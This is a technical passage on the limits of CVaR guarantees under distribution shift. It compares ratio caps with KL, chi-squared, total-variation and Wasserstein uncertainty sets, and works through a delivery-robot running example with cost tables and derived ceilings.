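The ratio cap limits the density ratio of every outcome. Two other common uncertainty sets, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball and the chi-squared ball, limit an average instead. Each contains all distributions Q whose divergence from P is at most a given size. The KL divergence is the mean, under Q, of the logarithm of the density ratio. The chi-squared divergence is the mean, under P, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. (Some authors halve it.) Because they limit only an average, both balls allow a very high ratio on an outcome that is rare enough.

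For a fair comparison, each set should be just large enough to cover the same kind of shift for any group of the stated size. The table gives the resulting upper bounds on expected cost in the running example.

| Uncertainty set | A 2% group rises to 10%, the rest shrinks in proportion | A 5% group becomes the whole of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap | 18.5 | 64 |
| Ratio limited above and below | 11.6 | 64 |
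| Chi-squared ball | 13.5 | 78 |
| KL ball | 12.9 | 93 |

In the first column, the chi-squared ball has size 0.33 and the KL ball 0.084. In the second, the sizes are 19 and 3.0, which are 1/α − 1 and the logarithm of 1/α. For the modest shift, the balls give lower ceilings than the cap because their sizes reflect how little most of the distribution changes. When a small group takes over entirely, the cap gives the lowest ceiling. Limiting the ratio on both sides gives a ceiling at least as low as the other sets do in both cases, but it requires knowing how far the probabilities of common outcomes can fall.

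Zhai and colleagues also prove that CVaR at the smallest group's share gives a ceiling no higher than that of a chi-squared ball, but their ball is larger than necessary. In the convention used here, its size is (1/α − 1)², or 361 at α = 0.05, although a ball of size 19 already contains every distribution within the cap. The larger ball would raise the ceiling in the second column from 78 to 100.

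The sets differ most when costs have no upper limit. Under a ratio cap, the worst expected cost is finite whenever the mean is. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) argues this for nonnegative costs. The excess (C − w)+ is at most C + |w|, so the quantity the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula minimises is finite for every w.

A KL ball offers no such protection. Suppose a cost exceeds any value c above 1 with probability 1/c³, so its mean is 1.5. Moving 0.1% of the probability to outcomes costing more than a million, while keeping their relative frequencies, raises the expected cost to about 1,500. The KL divergence is only about 0.03, because the density ratio of 10¹⁵ has a natural log of only 34.5 and applies to only 0.1% of Q. Moving smaller probabilities to higher costs can make the expected cost grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero.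 For the same cost distribution, a ratio cap of 20 limits the expected cost to 4.1, and a chi-squared ball of size 19 keeps it below 5.3.

Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove in *What's in a ball?* that, for any cost with a tail heavier than exponential, every KL ball, however small, contains distributions with an infinite mean. They recommend KL balls only for light-tailed costs. For tails that fall off as a power of the cost, as in this example, they recommend polynomial divergences, which include chi-squared. Even then, the worst-case mean over a chi-squared ball is finite only if the cost has finite variance.

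Kruse and colleagues study tails because they regard a misjudged tail as the most threatening kind of model error in finance and insurance, and one that limited data can seldom rule out. This concern is also an objection to the ratio cap. A cap of 20 allows each extreme cost to become at most 20 times as likely, so it excludes every tail that falls off more slowly than P's. The ceiling stays finite because the set leaves out these heavier tails, which are the ones they worry about.

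Whether that is a defect depends on how well P describes the tail. Deo (2025) argues in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* that a worst case can also overstate tail risk, and shows that for heavy-tailed costs, the worst CVaR over a chi-squared ball grows at a faster rate than CVaR under P as the tail fraction shrinks. This could leave an insurer holding far too much capital. A ratio cap avoids the faster growth. By the composition rule, a cap of 20 multiplies CVaR in the example above by 2.7 at every tail fraction. Deo proposes estimating the tail of P by extrapolating from moderately rare events, then excluding heavier tails, as a cap does.

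### The price in average performance

A system designed for the worst case usually does worse on average under P. *Worst-Case Sensitivity* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2020) analyses this trade-off using the rate at which the worst expected cost rises as an uncertainty set starts to grow from P alone, which it calls the worst-case sensitivity. When the set is small, minimising the worst expected cost is approximately the same as minimising the mean cost under P plus a penalty proportional to the sensitivity. A designer who accepts a higher mean therefore gets a lower sensitivity in return.

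| Uncertainty set | Worst-case sensitivity | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 1 + ε | Mean − lowest cost | 3.7 |
| Chi-squared or KL ball | Proportional to the standard deviation | Standard deviation 17.1 |
| Mean mixed with a small weight on CVaR | CVaR − mean | 60.3 at α = 0.05 |

The entry for the ratio cap depends on how far the mean lies above the best outcome and not separately on the worst, which is surprising for a measure that people choose to control bad outcomes. This happens because a cap slightly above 1 removes a little probability from the lowest-cost outcomes and spreads it evenly over all the others. In the running example, clean runs make up 90% of the total, so this continues up to a cap of 10, and until then the ceiling is the cap times the mean. If two robots both have at least 90% clean runs at zero cost, CVaR at α = 0.10 ranks them as their means do.

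When good outcomes vary more than bad ones, a small ratio cap can make a decision less robust. Gotoh and colleagues simulate a shop choosing how much stock to order. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high, and the shop pays a penalty for each sale it misses. Minimising the mean cost leads to an order of 24 units. Using a chi-squared ball raises the order to 44, which shortens the tail of high costs. Using a ratio cap of 1.45, equivalent to α = 0.69, lowers it from 24 to 18. The shop then gives up some of its most profitable outcomes and incurs larger penalties when demand is high, so the order of 18 is less robust than the order of 24 when judged by the chi-squared ball.

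Gotoh and colleagues conclude from such results that a ratio cap is a poor choice where losses can be large. That conclusion fits caps near 1, where their sensitivity applies. For larger caps, their formula gives a rate of (CVaR − VaR) divided by the cap, which depends only on the costs beyond the quantile. In the running example, the rate at a cap of 20 is (64 − 10)/20 = 2.7, all from collisions. A designer who expects only a small shift but cares about the bad tail can instead use a mixture of the mean and CVaR, as in the calculation that gave 11.6.

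Robustness can also greatly reduce the shop's expected profit. As the chi-squared ball grows, the sensitivity falls from 211 to 190 and expected profit falls from 13.2 to 10.3. Ordering 44 units lowers the sensitivity only slightly more, to 186, but cuts expected profit to 3.3. Gotoh and colleagues suggest changing the system when robustness reduces profit this much. If the shop can buy the right to return unsold stock at a fair price, the same order of 44 has a sensitivity of 178 with no further loss of expected profit.

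## Why situations absent from training escape the guarantee

If a staircase is absent from training, falls down it have zero probability under P. They also have zero probability under every distribution in CVaR's uncertainty set, however high the ratio cap, because the weights multiply the probabilities in P. Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that multiplicative weights affect only events with nonzero probability.

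### Costs that leave CVaR unchanged

Let C and C′ be two costs that differ only on a set N of outcomes with P(N) = 0. For any z, the events C ≤ z and C′ ≤ z can differ only inside N, so they have the same probability. The two costs therefore have the same distribution function F and the same quantiles. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so it is the same for C and C′ at every α.

Suppose two delivery robots behave identically in every situation that P contains, none of which involves an overheating battery. When a battery does overheat, the first robot shuts down, at a cost of 10, and the second catches fire, at a cost of 10,000. The robots still have the same CVaR at every α. They also have the same mean, the same variance and the same value of any other measure computed from F, so training that minimises one of these measures does not favour the safer robot.

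The guarantee does not cover Q if some set of outcomes has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P. When outcomes are continuous, every exact value has probability zero under P, but this alone does not exclude Q if Q also gives each value probability zero.

Even a very small α raises CVaR no higher than the essential maximum of the cost under P, which is 100 for both robots, so it may not cover the worst that can happen. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the same limit, also taking the maximum under the distribution that generates the data.

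### An outcome missing from the tests

Now suppose that the second robot's battery catches fire in 1% of runs in deployment, and that the other outcomes keep their relative frequencies.

| Outcome | Cost | P | Q | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0 | 0.90 | 0.8910 | 0.99 |
| Damaged parcel | 10 | 0.07 | 0.0693 | 0.99 |
| Collision | 100 | 0.03 | 0.0297 | 0.99 |
| Battery fire | 10,000 | 0 | 0.0100 | Not finite |

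The expected cost under Q is 0.99 × 3.7 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 103.7. CVaR under P is at most 100 at every α, so it doesn't bound the expected cost under Q, even though 99 runs in 100 still come from the same mix as in testing.

A small enough α can, in principle, cover an outcome that is very rare under P but not absent from it. If fires had a probability of one in 10,000 under P, their density ratio would be 100, and α = 0.01 would cover the shift with a ceiling of 199. If the probability were one in a million, α would have to be 0.0001, and the ceiling would again be 199. If the probability were zero, no α would be small enough. At α = 0.05, however, an evaluator can barely distinguish a fire probability of one in a million from zero by looking at CVaR, which is 64.2 in the first case and 64 in the second.

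Replacing the ratio cap with one of the balls from the previous section does not help. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite whenever Q gives positive probability to an outcome that P gives zero probability, so a ball of finite radius leaves out any such Q. Some other divergences stay finite, but researchers often add a condition that keeps every distribution within the support of P. Gao and Kleywegt object in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) that sets of this kind are often "not rich enough" to contain the distributions that matter.

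Missing outcomes are common when a system has many parts that can fail. Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim (2021), in *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties*, study networks such as power grids, where a network with n failure-prone nodes has 2ⁿ possible failure states. With 30 nodes that is more than a billion, so historical records can contain only a small part of them. The failures are not independent, since the loss of one transmission line can trigger the loss of others, so an operator cannot safely estimate the probability of a joint failure by multiplying the separate failure rates. If P is the empirical distribution of such records, its support contains only the failure states that have been recorded.

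### Removing outcomes and adding them

Every shift that CVaR covers, meaning every distribution Q within the ratio cap, can be produced by discarding some of the outcomes drawn from P. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) describes this relation as selective censoring. Suppose we draw outcomes from P, keep outcome i with probability αq_i/p_i and discard the rest. The cap ensures that this probability is at most 1. The outcomes kept have distribution Q and make up a fraction α of those drawn.

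For the battery fire, Q = 0.99P + 0.01H, where H is a distribution in which every run ends in a fire, so P is part of Q, rather than Q part of P. Statisticians call this Huber contamination. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) traces it to a 1964 paper by Huber, in which a known share of the data comes from an unknown distribution. If H can be anything, the worst expected cost under 1% contamination is 0.99 times the mean cost under P plus 0.01 times the highest possible cost, which P does not determine.

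Neither set of distributions contains the other. For example, the loading dock accounts for 2% of test runs, so moving every run there multiplies its weight by 50, which a cap of 50 allows. This shift is not a 1% contamination, because it removes 98% of P, while a 1% contamination keeps 99% of it.

CVaR can guard against data from another source in the test log, but not in deployment. Suppose 1% of the test log comes from some other machine and deployment consists only of genuine runs. Then P = 0.99Q + 0.01H, so Q makes up 99% of P, and CVaR covers Q at any α up to 0.99.

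The difference between removing and adding data matters more for an expected cost than for deciding which of two distributions produced a set of samples. Vallinayagam and colleagues study that decision when someone may have removed or added some of the data. They prove that the two kinds of interference require the same number of samples up to a constant factor, after a slight adjustment to the amount of interference. The best test for that task clips the evidence from each sample, which limits the effect of any added observation. An expected cost has no such limit, so each fire counts for its full 10,000.

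### A ceiling that allows for excess mass

If costs lie between 0 and a known maximum M, we can correct the ceiling for distributions that break the cap. Define the excess mass as

h = Σ (q_i − p_i/α)+

or the corresponding integral for densities. This is the part of Q's probability that lies above the ratio cap. Wherever p_i is zero, all of q_i counts towards it.

Split each q_i into the part within the cap, min(q_i, p_i/α), and the excess. The parts within the cap add up to 1 − h. Since the values p_i/α add up to 1/α, which is at least 1, there is room to add the missing h without exceeding the cap anywhere. The result is an allowed distribution, whose expected cost is at most CVaR. Costs are not negative, so adding probability cannot have lowered the total, and the parts within the cap contribute at most CVaR too. The excess has total probability h and costs at most M. Together,

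E_Q[C] ≤ CVaR + M·h

In the example at α = 0.05, only fires exceed the cap, so h = 0.01 and the ceiling is 64 + 10,000 × 0.01 = 164, which is above the true figure of 103.7. Repeating the duality argument with w equal to VaR tightens the correction to (M − VaR)·h and lowers the ceiling to 163.9.

The bound holds for every α, so we can choose the α that makes it lowest. Reducing α raises CVaR and can lower h, but h cannot fall below the probability that Q gives to outcomes outside the support of P. In this example h is 0.01 at every α, so the bound is lowest at α = 1, where it is 3.7 + 100 = 103.7. A smaller α would raise the bound by giving more weight to collisions, without reducing the term that accounts for the fire.

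An evaluator has to get h and M from a source other than P. With M = 10,000, lowering h from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the ceiling at α = 0.05 from 164 to 74. With h = 0.01, raising M to a million increases the ceiling to 10,064. M only has to limit the cost of outcomes above the cap, but the tests provide the least information about those outcomes. An engineer might estimate M from what the battery could set alight, and h from failure records of similar batteries.

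The same quantity has a long history in differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. An algorithm meets this standard if adding or removing one person's data changes the probabilities of its outputs by little. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes a strict version, which caps the ratio of the two output probabilities at e^ε, and a relaxed version, which requires

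Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ for every set S of outputs

With e^ε = 1/α, the smallest δ that works is h, because the worst set S is exactly the set of outcomes above the cap. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), a paper on testing privacy claims, calls h the hockey-stick divergence. Steinke advises keeping δ very small, for example at most one in a million, and treats it as a negligible probability of failure. Whether h is negligible in a bound on cost depends on M. An h of one in a million adds 0.01 to the ceiling if M is 10,000 and 1,000 if M is a billion.

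### Shared support is not enough

Excess mass can be large even when P and Q have the same support. Suppose a measurement X is normally distributed in training with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deployment shifts the whole distribution up by D. Both distributions give positive density to every number. The logarithm of the density ratio at x is Dx − D²/2, so the ratio exceeds any cap once x is large enough. Strictly speaking, then, no shift of this kind satisfies a ratio cap, however small the shift is.

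How much this matters depends on D. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derive exact formulas that give the excess mass as

h = Φ(D/2 − k/D) − (1/α) × Φ(−D/2 − k/D), where k is the natural logarithm of 1/α

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The first term is the share of Q lying where the ratio exceeds the cap, and the second subtracts the part of that share that the cap still allows. For a cap of 20, the results are:

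| Shift D, in standard deviations | Share of Q where the ratio exceeds 20 | Excess mass h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ | Below 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.002 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.18 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.57 |

For D = 3, the ratio passes 20 at x = 2.5. P has 0.6% of its probability above that point, and Q has 69%. Reducing h to 0.01 would require a cap of about 46,000, and CVaR would then depend on events that occur about once in 46,000 test runs.

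If the cost is X itself, CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.06. A shift of 3 raises the expected cost from 0 to 3, which exceeds this bound even though no new outcomes become possible. A shift of 2 raises it to 2, just under the bound, although the shifted distribution Q has an excess mass of 0.18. A distribution outside the set can still stay within the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

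Small shifts add up when there are many features. For independent normal features with equal spread, the formula uses the straight-line distance between the two sets of means. If each of 900 features moves by 0.1 standard deviations, the distance is 0.1 × √900 = 3. Then 69% of the new distribution lies above the cap, even though the change in any single feature is negligible.

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) finds the same difficulty in studies that compare treated and untreated patients. These studies commonly assume that the density ratio between the two groups is bounded above and below. The paper shows that two normal distributions can meet both bounds only if they are identical. CVaR bounds the ratio only from above, so it also permits a narrower normal distribution. For example, a normal distribution with the same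 mean and half the standard deviation has a density at most twice that of the original.

Their main theorem doesn't require normal distributions. With a lower limit of zero and an upper limit of 20, their formula applies to CVaR's cap. For uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1, the means under P and Q can differ by at most √19, or about 4.4. With 1,000 features, the average difference per feature is at most 0.14. Strong correlation between features loosens this limit, because most of the variation then lies in a few directions. Without such correlation, the more detail we use to describe each situation, the less plausible it is that a real change of site stays within a fixed cap.

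D'Amour and colleagues also show that a ratio limit restricts how well any classifier can tell the two groups apart. CVaR's cap requires P and Q to overlap by at least α, so a classifier that sees equal numbers of training and deployment records has an expected accuracy of at most 1 − α/2, or 97.5% for a cap of 20. Accuracy reliably above that on fresh records would show that the cap does not hold for the features the classifier uses. The cap can also fail when accuracy is low. In the battery example, no classifier can exceed 50.5% because 99% of deployment runs look just like test runs, yet no finite cap covers the fires.

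### Familiar situations with new consequences

A system can also get a different result in a situation it has often seen. To describe this, we need pairs of a situation and its consequence. At the loading dock, 30% of test runs ended in a collision. If a slippery new floor makes every dock run end in a collision, the pair (dock, collision) becomes 3.3 times as likely, which is within a cap of 20. If the floor instead sends robots over the edge at a cost of 10,000, and none fell in testing, the change is not a reweighting at any α, even though the dock is familiar.

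Suppose next that 10% of test runs used a corridor and that all of these were clean. In deployment, a new doorway opens onto the corridor, and half of the corridor runs end in collisions. The pair (corridor, collision) had probability zero in testing, so this is not a reweighting of pairs. But CVaR depends only on the distribution of costs, so its ceiling applies as long as no level of cost becomes more than 1/α times as likely. Collisions were already possible elsewhere, and their overall probability rises from 0.03 to 0.08, a ratio of 2.7. The expected cost is now 8.7, well below the ceiling of 64. If the robot instead hits people coming through the doorway, at a cost of 10,000 each time, the ceiling no longer applies because no test run had that cost, and the expected cost is 503.7.

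In sequential problems, the consequence of an action is the next state of the environment. Godbout and Durand start from Chow and colleagues' decomposition, which computes CVaR step by step and multiplies the probability of moving to each next state by a weight. A move with probability zero in training therefore keeps probability zero, even if its starting state and action are common.

Deterministic simulators are an extreme case because each action has only one possible result, whose weight must be 1. If the starting state is fixed and the policy is also deterministic, P assigns all its probability to a single trajectory. CVaR then equals both the mean and the maximum cost at every α, so training at α = 0.001 gives the same guarantee as training at α = 1. Adding random disturbances to the simulator lets CVaR reweight outcomes, but only those produced by the disturbances the designer included.

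### Whether smooth models close the gap

Learned systems can still generalise to new situations that resemble those in training. A robot's camera never records exactly the same image twice, but the robot copes because similar images lead to similar actions. If costs also vary smoothly across situations, the costs observed in one situation help predict the costs in similar ones.

If the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations, and Q is formed by taking an allowed reweighting of P and moving each situation by at most r, then the expected cost under Q is at most CVaR + L·r. With L = 5 per metre and r = 2 metres, the upper bound on the robot's expected cost at α = 0.05 rises from 64 to 74, but it now also covers places the robot has never been, if they are within 2 metres of situations in P.

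The extension depends on L and r. As Gao and Kleywegt explain, density ratios compare the probabilities of the same outcome under two distributions, so they contain no information about how close different outcomes are. Smoothness would extend a guarantee about the mean in the same way. If Q comes from moving the outcomes in P by at most 2 metres, the expected cost under Q is at most 3.7 + 10 = 13.7, and deriving this bound does not require CVaR. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* likewise proves that CVaR is stable when the data move a short distance, but only if the loss varies regularly with its input.

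Whether the assumption holds depends on the system and its surroundings. It has to hold for the cost, not just for the model's output. Two positions a centimetre apart can lie on opposite sides of the edge of the dock, and their costs can differ greatly even if the steering command varies smoothly between them. L must also be valid where there are no data to check it.

In *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems*, Kandel, Park and Moura (2021) train neural networks to predict whether a way of charging a battery will break its safety limits. They expect the largest prediction errors on data outside the training distribution, so they add a separate allowance for prediction error instead of relying on the networks to extrapolate.

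D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between assumptions in medicine. If researchers assume a model of how outcomes depend on patients' characteristics, they can estimate a treatment's average effect from groups that overlap less. For the delivery robot, a tested model of how stopping distance varies with floor friction might justify a claim about a new floor, but not one about battery fires, which no test run resembles.

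## Uncertainty sets that admit new situations, and their price

A guarantee covers battery fires only if some distributions in the uncertainty set give them positive probability. Several kinds of set include such distributions, but each relies on information that P does not contain, such as the highest possible cost or a distance between situations. The resulting upper bound on expected cost is only as trustworthy as that information.

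### How fast the penalty grows

An f-divergence applies a penalty function φ to each outcome's density ratio and averages the penalties under P. The penalty is zero at a ratio of 1.

Divergence = Σ p_i φ(q_i/p_i)

Suppose an outcome has a fixed probability q under Q and a probability p under P that shrinks to 0. Its term in the sum is pφ(s), where s = q/p, and this equals q × φ(s)/s. As p shrinks, s grows, so at p = 0 the term is q times the limit of φ(s)/s. If that limit is infinite, no ball of finite size contains Q. If it is finite, the new outcome adds only a finite amount, so a large enough ball contains Q.

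Kuhn and colleagues tabulate these limits. The last three columns of the table below show how much a battery fire with probability 0.01 under Q adds to each divergence, depending on the fire's probability under P.

| Divergence | φ(s) | Limit of φ(s)/s | P: 1 in 10,000 | P: 1 in a million | P: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | s log s − s + 1 | Infinite | 0.036 | 0.082 | Infinite |
| Pearson chi-squared | (s − 1)² | Infinite | 0.98 | 100 | Infinite |
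| Total variation | ½\|s − 1\| | ½ | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Reverse KL | −log s + s − 1 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Neyman chi-squared | (s − 1)²/s | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The chi-squared balls in earlier sections use Pearson's version. It is safer to check the formula than to rely on the name, because *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, by Love and Bayraksan, uses "χ²-distance" for Neyman's version and "modified χ²-distance" for Pearson's.

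Love and Bayraksan call it "popping" a scenario when a divergence lets the worst case give positive probability to a scenario that has none under P. They call it "suppressing" a scenario when the worst case can give zero probability to one that has positive probability under P. CVaR fits the same scheme, with a penalty of zero up to the ratio cap and infinity above it, so it can suppress scenarios but not pop them. Reverse KL can pop but not suppress, and total variation can do both.

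They also prove that only the costliest scenario can pop. Assigning a given amount of probability to any new outcome incurs the same penalty, so the worst case assigns all of it to the costliest one. If the robot could fall down a staircase at a cost of 1,000 or catch fire at a cost of 10,000, and neither happened in testing, the worst case includes fires but not falls.

The total probability that can move to outcomes absent from the nominal distribution depends only on the size of the ball. For a reverse KL ball of size r, it is at most 1 − e^(−r), or about 1% for r = 0.01. Gao and Kleywegt object that this limit ignores how extreme the new outcome is. At r = 0.01, the limit is about 1% for both a scratched panel and a fire that destroys the building.

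With little data, the worst case can give an unobserved scenario a very large probability. Love and Bayraksan study a planning problem for two electricity generators with six scenarios. In one test, five scenarios have one observation each and the most expensive has none. They size a reverse KL ball as an approximate 95% confidence region, and the worst case gives the unobserved scenario a probability of 63%. Their formula for the ball's size divides by the number of observations, so with 500 observations that probability would fall to about 1.1%. Shrinking the ball as data accumulate makes sense for sampling error, but running more tests at one site does not make a new site more similar to it.

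### Moving a share of the probability anywhere

The total variation distance between P and Q is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. Let M be the highest possible cost. In the worst case within a distance r, a share r leaves the cheapest outcomes and moves to an outcome that costs M. What stays behind is the worst fraction 1 − r of outcomes under P, so the highest expected cost is

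r·M + (1 − r) × CVaR at tail fraction 1 − r

For r = 0.01 and M = 10,000, the ceiling is 100 + 3.7 = 103.7. The tail fraction in the formula is 0.99, so the CVaR term is close to an ordinary mean and nearly all of the ceiling comes from M.

The worst case under Huber contamination, r·M + (1 − r) × mean, is 100 + 3.66, almost the same as under total variation. Love and Bayraksan call this "reverse CVaR" because it sets a lower limit of 1 − r on every density ratio, whereas CVaR sets an upper limit. Every outcome in P loses the same proportion of its probability, whereas under total variation the lowest-cost outcomes lose theirs first. This difference hardly matters when M is large.

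Without a limit on cost, both ceilings are infinite for any positive r, however small.

Readers also need to check whether an author restricts the ball to the support of P. If so, the essential maximum replaces M in the formula, and the robot's ceiling drops from 103.7 to 0.01 × 100 + 3.7 = 4.7, which does not cover fires.

Total variation also gives a loose bound for ordinary reweighting. Covering a shift that moves every run to the loading dock, up from 2% in testing, requires r = 0.98. The worst-case expected cost is then 0.98 × 10,000 + 0.02 × 100 = 9,802, because the ball also contains a distribution in which 98% of runs end in a fire.

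A better set for this purpose keeps the ratio cap but exempts a share h of the probability from it, which is the situation the excess-mass bound describes. The highest expected cost over this set is

h·M + (1 − h) × CVaR at tail fraction α(1 − h)

With α = 0.02 and h = 0.01, the set includes a shift that moves every run to the dock, and also a site where 1% of runs end in a fire. The expected cost over this set is at most 100 + 99 = 199. At α = 1, the formula becomes the one for total variation.

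### Moving situations a limited distance

A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability can move, rather than letting a small amount move anywhere. The 1-Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability can move to turn P into Q. Computer scientists call it the earth mover's distance. With a radius of 0.5 metres, every run can move 0.5 metres, or 1% of runs can move 50 metres.

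If the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for every Q in a ball of radius r,

CVaR under Q ≤ CVaR under P + L·r/α

The reason is that CVaR under Q is a weighted average of costs, with weights of at most 1/α. Each cost exceeds the cost at the situation's original position by at most L times the distance moved. With these weights, the original costs average at most CVaR under P, and the distances average at most 1/α times their plain average, which is r.

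With L = 1 per metre, r = 0.5 metres and α = 0.05, the added term is 10, so the robot's ceiling rises from 64 to 74. The factor 1/α appears because all the movement can be in the tail. If only the 5% of runs with the highest cost move, each can move 10 metres while the average movement over all runs stays at 0.5 metres.

Limiting a different summary of the distances changes the added term:

| What r limits | Added to CVaR | For L = 1, r = 0.5, α = 0.05 |
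|---|---|---|
| Average distance (1-Wasserstein) | L·r/α | 10 |
| Root-mean-square distance (2-Wasserstein) | L·r/√α | 2.2 |
| Greatest distance (∞-Wasserstein) | L·r | 0.5 |

Kuhn and colleagues prove that the 1-Wasserstein bound is exact when the cost is convex, L is the smallest valid constant, and situations can lie anywhere in an unbounded space. In general, no single distribution attains the bound, so their proof uses a sequence of distributions that move less and less probability further and further in the direction where cost rises fastest. A robot in a building has limited room to move, so the bound is still valid for it but may be too high.

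If cost grows faster than linearly with distance, the worst-case expected cost over a 1-Wasserstein ball is infinite, however small the ball's radius r. Suppose cost equals the square of the distance from some point. Moving a share r/d of the runs outwards by a large distance d keeps the average movement at r but adds about r·d to the expected cost, which grows without limit as d increases.

Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use squared errors and a 2-Wasserstein ball, for which the worst case is finite. They forecast hourly prices on an American wholesale electricity market from demand forecasts. They trained on two months of 2013 and tested on a third month, chosen because its price spikes exceeded any in the training data. Their method finds the linear forecast with the lowest worst-case CVaR at α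 = 0.01, and they compared it with a forecast that minimises the worst-case mean error.

The CVaR version had a lower CVaR on the test month at every radius tested, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, but was slightly less accurate on ordinary days. Both versions improved as the radius first rose from zero, so allowing movement helped beyond what CVaR achieved alone. This evidence is weak because the test month has 31 days and each day counts as one outcome, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is the error on the worst day.

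Al Taha and Bitar suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, which means trying several values on data held back from training. This works only if the held-back data contain the kind of shift that matters. Jackiewicz, Kasperski and Zieliński (2023), in *Wasserstein robust combinatorial optimization problems*, quote a formula for a radius large enough that the uncertainty set contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence, given N samples of n uncertain costs. This radius allows only for sampling error. For n above 2 and enough data, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n), so with ten uncertain costs, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data.

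These problems can also be hard to solve. Al Taha and Bitar's problem reduces to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. But Jackiewicz and colleagues prove that finding the network path with the lowest worst-case CVaR is strongly NP-hard for every α below 1, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Their proof applies even when the ball has radius zero, so the difficulty comes from CVaR and not from the ball.

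### What the distance has to capture

Gao and Kleywegt illustrate the choice of distance with three versions of a photograph: the true image, a low-contrast version recorded by a poor camera, and a version so dark that it shows little detail. They compare how many pixels have each shade of grey. The KL divergence measured from the recorded image is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so every KL ball around the recorded image that contains the true image also contains the dark one. The 1-Wasserstein distances are 30.7 and 84.0. They sensibly place the true image closer, because losing contrast changes each pixel's shade only a little.

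That distance works for changes in contrast, but it ignores where each shade appears. If the pixels of a photograph of a clear path are rearranged to show a person lying on the path, the distance between the two images is zero. A robot's designer would need a distance that puts those two images far apart, and would have to know in advance that this difference matters.

The distance between a clean run and a battery fire can't be measured in metres, so the designer has to choose it, but this choice does not lower the ceiling. If fires are close to ordinary runs, the cost rises steeply and L is large. If they are far away, r has to be large for the ball to include them. The mean cost is 3.7 under P and 103.7 when 1% of runs end in a fire. A valid ceiling on the mean must cover that increase, so L·r must be at least about 100 whatever distance is chosen. At α = 0.05, the added term in the CVaR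 bound is then at least about 2,000.

The bound also becomes uninformative when cost jumps suddenly. Suppose that in 2% of runs the robot passes 10 centimetres from the edge of the dock and finishes cleanly, and that a fall costs 10,000. Moving these runs over the edge takes an average shift, across all runs, of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 metres, so a ball with a radius of two millimetres contains a distribution with an expected cost of about 204. No finite L describes a true jump. If we treat the edge as a slope one centimetre wide, L is a million per metre, and the added term at α = 0.05 is 40,000, four times the cost of a fall.

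The worst case can still be computed without L. For a limit r on the greatest distance, Kuhn and colleagues prove that the highest expected cost is the mean, under P, of the highest cost within r of each situation. Developers use the same substitution in adversarial training, which trains a neural network on inputs altered to cause the most error. For an average distance r, Gao and Kleywegt prove that the highest expected cost is

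the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λ·r + E_P[the highest value of (cost at z − λ × distance to z) over all situations z]

Here λ is the penalty per metre moved. For n test runs, they show that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that moves each run to a single new situation, except that it may split one run between two. An engineer can inspect these situations and ask whether they are realistic. CVaR only reweights a list of costs, so it produces no new situations to inspect. But computing the new situations requires a simulator or another model that gives the cost of untested situations.

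### Combining movement with reweighting

The ceiling of 74 already covers a combined shift in which situations first move by half a metre on average and then some become up to 20 times as likely, because CVaR under Q allows for reweighting Q within the cap. The reweighting can favour the situations that moved furthest. If the reweighting comes first and r limits the average movement after it, the lower ceiling of CVaR + L·r, or 64.5, from the previous section applies. An engineer who measures sensor drift across the whole test programme therefore needs the higher ceiling, while one who measures it in deployment data can use the lower. If r instead limits the greatest distance any situation moves, the order makes no difference.

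Another combination lets every situation move up to a fixed distance and a small share of the probability move anywhere. Kuhn and colleagues solve a version called the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, in which the same number r limits both the distance and the share. The solution is the total variation formula with each cost replaced by the highest cost within distance r. Using one number for both makes the set depend on whether distance is measured in metres or centimetres, but the argument also works with two separate limits. With L = 1, a distance limit of half a metre, a share limit of 1% and M = 10,000, the robot's ceiling is at most 100 + 3.7 + 0.5 = 104.2.

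In *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2024) attach a weight to every outcome and let the worst case change both the weight and the outcome. The solution pairs each original scenario with its altered version, so an analyst can see how much of the damage comes from scenarios becoming more frequent and how much comes from changes to the scenarios themselves. The designer has to choose how heavily to penalize each kind of change relative to the other.

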